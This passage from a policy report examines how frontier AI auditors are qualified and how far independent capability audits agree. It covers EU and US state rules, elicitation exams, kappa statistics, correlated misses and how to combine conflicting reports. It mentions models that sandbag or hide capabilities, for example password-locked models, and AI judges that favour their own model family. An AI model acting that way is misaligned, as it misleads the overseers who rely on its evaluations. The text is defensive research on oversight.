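Appendix 3.5 is stricter about external evaluators, who must have significant expertise in the subject and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. The other two conditions concern information security and confidentiality. The appendix doesn't define "significant" or set a minimum amount of experience, so the developer has to make the initial decision about who qualifies.

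A developer that reads "significant" strictly is more likely to qualify for the exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. A second exemption covers models that are similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already passed an assessment. The developer makes that comparison itself, partly from benchmark scores. If its own team doesn't draw out the new model's full capabilities, the resulting low score could help the developer qualify for this exemption and avoid hiring an outside team that would have noticed the poor elicitation.

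### Accreditation and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. Specialty endorsements suit elicitation because methods that work on one kind of task often fail on another. A team might qualify for an endorsement in hacking but not in biology. Where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise, the paper suggests subcontracting or consortia. A group of hackers could work with a biology laboratory instead of hiring its own biologists, though the developer would have to trust more organisations with an unreleased model.

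The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which matters because an entry test can't show how carefully the auditor works afterwards. But to judge elicitation, its inspectors would need to be about as good at it as the auditors, and they would come from the same small pool of experts. The paper also calls for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. These could include how often another team later got a much higher score from the same model.

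The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine more of the company. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

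In the paper's executive summary, the levels differ in access, reliance on the company and breadth, but not in elicitation. Better access helps with elicitation, for example by letting the auditor fine-tune the model, but two teams with the same access could still report very different scores, as Auditors A and B did. An audit that rules out deception by the company could still miss sandbagging by the model. An audit could carry a separate grade for elicitation, based on how often the team finds capabilities in control models.

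The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. Someone can be very good at checking whether a company follows its testing procedure without being able to run the test well. Accreditation under this standard is therefore relevant to governance audits, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as evidence of elicitation skill.

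The qualifications an auditor needs also depend on the auditor's role. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three functions. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them. In robustness assessments, they test the model with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

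Even for replication, the Forum expects assessors to combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, for example by having a biologist help with tests for biological weapons. But an assessor who copies the developer's setup exactly will also copy its elicitation gap. A robustness assessment can close that gap but requires much more skill at elicitation. A single licence for all assessors would therefore be too strict for some of this work or too lenient for the rest.

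### State laws

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must list any certifications it has, describe its services in up to 500 words, submit its standard operating procedure, and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or valid. It doesn't have to pass an exam or hold any certification.

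For each audit, the law requires the people assigned to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for the work, including any specialised expertise. The auditor first judges whether its team meets this standard, and the state may investigate if someone complains. Judging the team as a whole is sensible because few people know both virology and scaffolds. A regulator would still need to check that at least one member is good at eliciting a model's capabilities.

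The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they comply with their profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, so accountants still can't take on work they don't understand. But the exemption seems to cover any further competence standards the state adopts. If California later used such standards to require an exam in elicitation, licensed accountants might not have to take it.

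The second law sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish, by 2028, criteria for designating them. It must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and can assess a model's risks. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, expects the law to ensure appropriate expertise and credible methods. Whether it does will depend on the criteria. The agency could learn a good deal by reading an applicant's account of its elicitation methods, but it could learn more by watching the applicant use them.

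The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 for developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million. In the engrossed text (a version from before final passage), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications after several parties raised concerns, including Anthropic, which the law would presumably cover.

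All three laws concern audits of controls or compliance more than tests of what a model can do. Elicitation can still matter in such an audit. An Illinois developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities. If the developer promises in its framework to match a skilled attacker's elicitation, the auditor has to judge whether it did so. An auditor without expertise in elicitation could confirm that the developer ran the tests, but not that its elicitation was strong enough.

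| Rule or proposal | Competence requirement | Who judges it first | Evidence of elicitation skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluation teams | Technical and subject expertise, shown for example by a PhD, a published method or three years' work | Developer | Indirect |
| EU Code, external evaluators | Subject expertise, with skill and experience in evaluating models | Developer | Experience, with no minimum |
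| California AB 1405 | Team collectively has the necessary skills | Auditor | None specified |
| California SB 813 | "Sufficient technical expertise" | State agency | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with safety experts | Developer that hires the auditor | None specified |
| Proposed accreditation programme | Tiered certificates and specialty endorsements | Accrediting body | Depends on the design |

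A draft federal law would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the state bill. The Center would set the organisations' qualifications and could suspend or revoke their licences. It already runs its own capability tests, so it would be better placed than most licensing bodies to judge elicitation.

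### What a credential can predict

Credentials are easy to check and screen for subject knowledge. How well they identify people who are good at elicitation depends on how much more likely those people are than others to have them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of applicants are good at elicitation, and 60% of these and 40% of the rest have a PhD. Requiring a PhD would raise the share of good elicitors among those admitted from 30% to 39%, but it would turn away 40% of the good ones. A practical exam that 90% of the good elicitors and 20% of the others pass would raise the share to 66% and turn away only 10% of the good ones.

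The real figures are unknown. A PhD may predict elicitation skill better than it does in this example, particularly if the research involved language models. This uncertainty is a reason to accept credentials as evidence of subject knowledge and to test elicitation skill directly.

Examiners could give candidates several models with capabilities that the examiners know about, such as the password-locked models from research on sandbagging, and a fixed budget for each. Using more models can better distinguish skilled teams from weaker ones. If the pass mark is three out of four, a team that finds such capabilities 90% of the time will pass 95% of the time, but a team that finds them half the time will still pass 31% of the time. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, these pass rates are 93% and 5%, but the examination would take ten weeks at one week per model.

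Some skills take fewer resources to test. Examiners could give candidates a batch of transcripts from an automated auditor, as in Anthropic's experiment with saboteurs, to see whether the candidates notice refusals, broken tools and signs of cheating.

BSA, a software industry association, considered California's framework for verification organisations premature. Legislators had by then dropped a plan for the state to write its own safety standards, so the state will designate experts before the field has agreed on much of what they should do. This lack of agreement is a serious problem for a written examination, which needs agreed answers, but less so for a practical one, because examiners don't need to prescribe a method to see whether a candidate brought out the hidden capability.

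A practical examination has weaknesses of its own. A capability that researchers hid may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knew about. Candidates will also learn the solutions unless the examiners keep preparing new models. If developers supply those models, they gain some influence over who may audit them.

### Too few experts

Several business groups argued in a letter opposing AB 1405 that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct. In the same letter, they called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If certification became compulsory before many auditors could get it, there would be fewer audits at first, or the few certified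 auditors would have less time for each model.

Developers are among the best places to learn elicitation because their staff work with new models before anyone else. Excluding all their former staff from auditing would remove much of the available skill. AB 1405's narrower rule bars people from working on an audit of a former employer within 12 months of leaving if they had material responsibility for what the audit covers. They may audit the company's competitors in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods, both for people moving from developers to auditors and for those moving the other way.

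Requiring auditors to wait a year before auditing a former employer's models is worthwhile, even though much of what they know about those models will be out of date by then. An auditor has an obvious reason to go easy on work she was recently responsible for, and the audit team can hire someone else with similar skills more easily than it can remove that bias.

Strict entry rules also protect established firms. Under the Illinois wording, a company founded last month by three leading safety researchers might struggle to show experience employing experts, while a large consultancy that has hired a few contractors could easily do so. Reputation is also an unreliable guide, since the best team in Palisade's contests entered uninvited.

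Tiered certification could help newcomers, who might start with replications or lower-risk models and take on more as they build a record. A low-fee examination open to anyone would help too. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, quoted in the committee's analysis, suggests that governments explore licensing evaluators and also provide or arrange funding for them, including resources for new organisations. Licensing without that support would favour firms that can afford months of preparation.

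### Knowledge that goes out of date

A PhD or three years of relevant work doesn't guarantee that an auditor knows current elicitation methods, which change quickly. The three years may all date from before models could use tools. An auditor who qualified in early 2025 could have learned that modest token budgets were enough, just before newer models began to make good use of much larger ones.

Accrediting bodies can require recertification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the Californian bill would have had the Attorney General designate certifying organisations for renewable three-year terms. The final law sets no fixed term, but it requires the agency to review its criteria regularly in light of new technology and each organisation to report annually on changes to its methods and application. Updated criteria help only if the agency also applies them to organisations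 it has already designated.

Three years is probably too long for a certificate in elicitation to stay valid, but a ten-week examination every year would take up about a fifth of a team's time. An accrediting body could instead hold the full examination once and then test auditors on one or two new models each year, with an extra test after a major change in methods. Auditors who regularly reach scores that other teams can't beat could take fewer tests.

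The certificate should also be tied to the people who earned it. Most of these rules set qualifications for organisations, but an organisation can lose much of its skill when one or two engineers leave. The Illinois bill requires each audit report to list the personnel involved. With a similar list, a regulator could check whether the people who tested the model had passed the examination.

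## How could agreement between auditors be tested?

Two auditors who pass the same examination can still reach different conclusions about the same model. To find out how often this happens, someone has to give several auditors the same model and compare their reports. Testing laboratories have long compared their results this way, and much of their method would work for AI audits.

### How much of the variation comes from the auditor

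ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures the same thing again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure it with their own staff and equipment. In terms of variances,

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance.

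Suppose three auditors each measure the same model twice.

| Auditor (invented) | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 40% | 39% |
| B | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| C | 47% | 45% | 46% |

Each auditor's two scores differ by 2 points, so the repeatability variance is 2 (half the squared difference). The three auditors' averages have a variance of 82.3. Noise between runs accounts for 1 of that, because averaging two scores halves the repeatability variance. The between-auditor variance is therefore 81.3, and adding the repeatability variance gives a reproducibility variance of 83.3. The standard deviations are 1.4 points for repeatability and 9.1 for reproducibility.

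As a rule of thumb, two single results differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time. This limit is about 4 points when one auditor repeats her own work and 26 points when two different auditors are compared. A margin of error based only on one auditor's repeated runs would therefore be far too narrow to cover differences between auditors.

Three auditors are too few to reliably estimate the spread between auditors. If auditors' averages follow a normal distribution, the true spread could be from half to six times the measured spread. With ten auditors, the range would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

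ISO 5725 also assumes that every laboratory follows the same written method. That fits a round with a standard setup, but not an open-ended round in which auditors choose their own prompts and scaffolds. Calculating the variances separately for each round would be best, because auditors can disagree for different reasons in each. In the open-ended round, the average of the auditors' scores (47% in the example) has no special meaning, because each score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

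Repeating an audit also measures different things depending on how much of the work is redone. Rerunning a finished setup takes little effort but only measures variation due to chance. Redoing the elicitation from scratch would show how much a team's result depends on which ideas it happened to try. The original team can't forget what worked the first time, so a second team from the same organisation could do it instead.

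### Agreement on conclusions

A regulator often needs to know whether a model is above or below a danger threshold, so agreement on that conclusion may matter more than agreement on scores. To test for it, two auditors could independently judge the same ten models.

| Invented example | B: below threshold | B: above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A: below threshold | 7 | 1 |
| A: above threshold | 1 | 1 |

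They agree on eight of the ten models, or 80%. But each auditor puts eight models below the threshold and two above. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a widely used agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

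A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These auditors' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Raw agreement is most misleading when dangerous models are rare, just as it is for financial auditors when nearly all opinions are clean. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports an example from a different task. An AI judge read 398 pairs of self-descriptions by AI companions (chatbots designed to keep people company) and decided whether the two in each pair were redundant. It marked 5.8% of the pairs as redundant when prompted in Japanese and 0.3% when prompted in English. The two sets of verdicts must have matched on about 94% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.08.

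Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the two auditors had agreed that four models were below the threshold and four above, and split on the other two as before, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60. Comparing kappas from groups of models with different shares of dangerous ones is therefore risky. Publishing the whole table avoids this problem. In the original example, each auditor agreed with seven out of eight of the other's below-threshold verdicts, but with only half of the above-threshold ones. A regulator would probably care most about the second figure.

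Ten models are too few to estimate kappa with any precision. In this example, the 95% interval runs from below zero to perfect agreement. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.2 would take about 150 models, far more than developers release at the frontier in a year. Researchers could add older models or models altered for the purpose. They could also compare verdicts on individual tasks, which are plentiful, but this would measure agreement on grading, not on the final conclusion.

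### The same evidence or separate evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for publishing measures of audit quality, including inter-rater reliability, which it defines as whether auditors reach similar conclusions "given the same evidence". This is narrower than testing whether auditors would agree if each gathered their own evidence. In the invented hacking audit from the first section, Auditor A measured 38% and Auditor B 57%. If B had only read A's transcripts, B would probably have reported 38% too, and they would have agreed on a score 34 points below what the relevant actor could reach.

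The paper also suggests that inspectors could have a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access, which would test both steps. However, it says other auditors should be able to reproduce an audit's key steps, except for techniques unique to the original auditor. This exception could cover private scaffolds, and scaffolds are one of the main reasons auditors' scores differ. A confidential inspection could include private scaffolds.

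The table compares four possible tests. The costs are rough and assume that an audit takes four people 20 business days, or 640 hours.

| Test | What the auditors share | What it measures | Staff time (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | One auditor's transcripts | Agreement on grading and interpretation | 25 hours for 100 transcripts at 15 minutes each |
| Two blind audits | The model, access and question | Agreement on the whole audit | Another 640 hours |
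| Proficiency test | A common model sent to many teams | How each team compares with the others | 160 hours per team for a one-week test |
| Planted capability | A model with a known hidden ability | Accuracy as well as agreement | As above, plus the time to build the models |

### Re-grading

Re-grading takes little enough work to include in most audits. A second auditor scores a random sample of transcripts by the same written rules, without seeing the first auditor's grades.

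*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test of agreement in which two assessors used the same fixed set of evidence to rate the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60% of the controls and differed by more than one level on only one. Weighted kappa, which counts ratings that are close as partial agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalised larger disagreements. The assessors disagreed most when a document described a control but the evidence contained nothing they could inspect to confirm it. An AI auditor faces a similar choice when a model's output describes a step as completed but the log has no record of it.

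In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had three AI models audit 300 solutions to difficult science problems, looking for those that reached the answer by a shortcut, such as guessing, instead of a valid derivation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 92.5% of solutions, with a kappa of 0.81. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, flagging 46.4% of solutions, compared with about 26% for each of the others. Agreement among all three was only 0.62 on a similar coefficient.

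The close agreement between Gemini and Claude did not mean that they were right. Ren and colleagues also had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions without seeing the AI verdicts. A panel of the three models, with an improved prompt, missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found. The experts checked whether the model actually did the crucial steps, while an AI auditor could accept text that only looked rigorous. In one solution, the model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The AI auditor accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

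Auditors can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In an earlier version of the test, the AI auditor and the experts both flagged 67 solutions but named the same type of shortcut in fewer than half of them. Such differences matter more for deciding which safeguard to add than for concluding whether a capability is present.

### Blind audits and proficiency tests

Two blind audits come closest to answering the regulator's question. Both teams need the same model version, access, budget and threshold, and neither should see the other's results. They should record their methods and criteria for success before they start. Ideally, neither team would know about the other audit, since people may work harder when they expect a comparison. This would be difficult to arrange because the developer has to support both teams, and its staff could easily mention the other audit.

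A regulator could limit the cost by having a few randomly chosen audits repeated. Joint exercises like the international network's could also provide some of this information at almost no extra cost, if the organisers published each team's baseline scores separately.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of such tests. An open-weight model makes a convenient item because every team can receive an identical copy. A common way to score a laboratory is

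z = (its result − the reference value) / the standard deviation the organiser allows.

A z-score of 3 or more in either direction usually counts as unsatisfactory.

When nobody knows the true value, organisers often use a consensus of the participants as the reference value, which is a problem for capability audits. Suppose five teams measure 38%, 44%, 46%, 57% and 72% on the same hacking tasks, and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 8 points. If the reference value is the median of 46%, the team that got 72% has a z-score of 3.25 and fails, although it elicited the most capability. The highest score that another team can reproduce would be a better reference value, and only results far below it should count against a team.

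*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites one proficiency study of an automated checking tool. Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, published results from 2,940 evaluations of its tool in 60 cases. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean records, which puts its false alarm rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. The study is a useful model because it measured both missed faults and false alarms, but Certisyn was testing its own product, and the test did not involve auditing an AI agent.

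*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) proposes an audit procedure with two steps that require judgement, and states that its authors have not measured agreement between human auditors. They had an AI auditor make eight of these decisions. It matched their answer key on seven, and the mismatch on the eighth turned out to be due to a mistake in the key.

### Models with a known answer

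Blind audits can show that two auditors disagree, but not which one is right. If researchers plant a capability in a model, as they did in the hidden-objective experiment, they can count each auditor's misses. They also need models without the capability, because an auditor who flagged every model would have no misses. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give an auditor's detection limits and false alarm rate together.

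Planted capabilities also make it possible to see whether auditors miss the same ones. This determines how much a second audit is worth. Suppose each of two auditors misses a capability with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. Then

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two auditors each miss 10% of dangerous capabilities, together they will miss 1% if their errors are independent, about 5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.44, and 10% if it is 1. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model has a dangerous capability, as in the earlier example, would lower that probability to 9% after one clean result. A second clean result would lower it to 1% if the auditors' errors are independent, but only to about 5% if the correlation is 0.44.

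Two auditors may not be enough to estimate how much a larger group would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Taiko Toeda's replication of their work, which compares two explanations for the same correlation between two auditors' misses. Either some faults are invisible to every auditor, or faults vary in difficulty. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of about 0.44, two auditors would both miss 4.9% of faults under either explanation. But nine auditors would all miss the same 4.6% of faults under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second. Tests therefore need at least three auditors for each model with planted faults, and preferably more, to show whether further audits would help.

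### Why auditors make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then running the versions together and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 versions written to the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

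A later analysis, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. It concludes that minor differences in how the teams worked would probably not reduce these shared failures much. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. The result covers only one program, but later theory offers a plausible general explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two auditing teams with nothing in common could likewise miss the same capability because it is hard to elicit.

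In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing whether errors in safety-critical software are independent becomes impractical at very low failure rates. The same problem applies to AI audits. Showing with 95% confidence that two auditors would jointly miss fewer than one capability in a thousand would take about 3,000 planted capabilities without a joint miss.

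AI assistants add another source of shared errors, since auditors at different organisations may use the same model to write prompts or read transcripts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how similar different models' errors are. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. After the same design-effect correction as for repeated attempts at one task, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9%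 of the time.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors, but not by much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge, whereas in Kohli's experiments the best judge did about as well as the panel or better. These tasks involved grading short texts, so errors could be more or less correlated among AI auditors of dangerous capabilities.

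AI judges can also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that each model family it tested received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family. An auditor who uses a developer's model to grade that developer's new release could therefore be too lenient. Ren and colleagues did not let models audit their own solutions, although this reduced the panel's agreement with experts from 77.7% to 75.4%.

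Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors report how independent each audit was in three respects: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. Each respect gets a grade from 0 to 3, and the lowest becomes the overall grade. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it ran the developer's model on logs the developer could rewrite. In their calculations, an internal audit that relies on the same model family catches only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure follows from values they assumed, and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary two of those values.

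Their scheme mainly compares an auditor with the system it audits, but a regulator could also use it to compare two auditors. Auditors who share tools can miss the same things even if their staff and models are different. For example, Certisyn's software stopped reading some web pages at 8,388,608 bytes, so any two auditors who relied on its records would have missed whatever came after that point, however carefully they worked.

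### When auditors disagree

A regulator may receive one report that finds a dangerous capability and another that doesn't. The rule for combining them can change the result a great deal. When Ren and colleagues compared three AI auditors, 22.0% of solutions counted as shortcuts if all three auditors had to agree, and 29.5% if two were enough. Their published figures imply about 47% if one was enough.

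A majority vote is a poor rule for capability audits because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If one team gets a model to break into a server and nine teams don't, the model can still do it. The regulator should first have another team repeat the successful setup. If it works again, and the relevant actor could use it, the capability is present whatever the other auditors found. When audits produce scores, the regulator should likewise use the highest score that can be reproduced on new tasks.

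Repeating a positive result matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of auditors. If each auditor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a capability, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three auditors and 40% with ten.

Some successes are hard to repeat, for example when an expert elicited a capability in a long conversation and can't fully explain how. The regulator then has to weigh the two reports by how reliable the auditors are. Suppose Auditor B reports a capability. B detects a real capability 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, so B's report multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Auditor A finds nothing and never raises false alarms. If A would have found a real capability half the time, A's report multiplies the odds by 0.5. Starting from even odds, the regulator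 ends up at 9 to 1, or 90%. If A would have found it 90% of the time, A's report multiplies the odds by 0.1, and the regulator ends up at 1.8 to 1, or 64%. This calculation assumes that the auditors' errors are independent, and it uses detection rates that can only come from tests with known answers.

Averaging auditors' scores makes sense when they used the same setup and the scores differ by chance. If they graded the same transcripts differently, a third person should apply the written rules to the disputed cases, and the auditors should clarify the rules before the next audit. Where the rules leave a real choice of method, as with METR's three ways of counting cheating, publishing the result under each method is more informative.

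None of these rules works if the developer can choose which reports the regulator sees. If a model is dangerous and each auditor has an independent 30% chance of missing the danger, a developer that commissions three audits has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Those terms could require the developer to register every audit before it begins and to send the regulator all the results.
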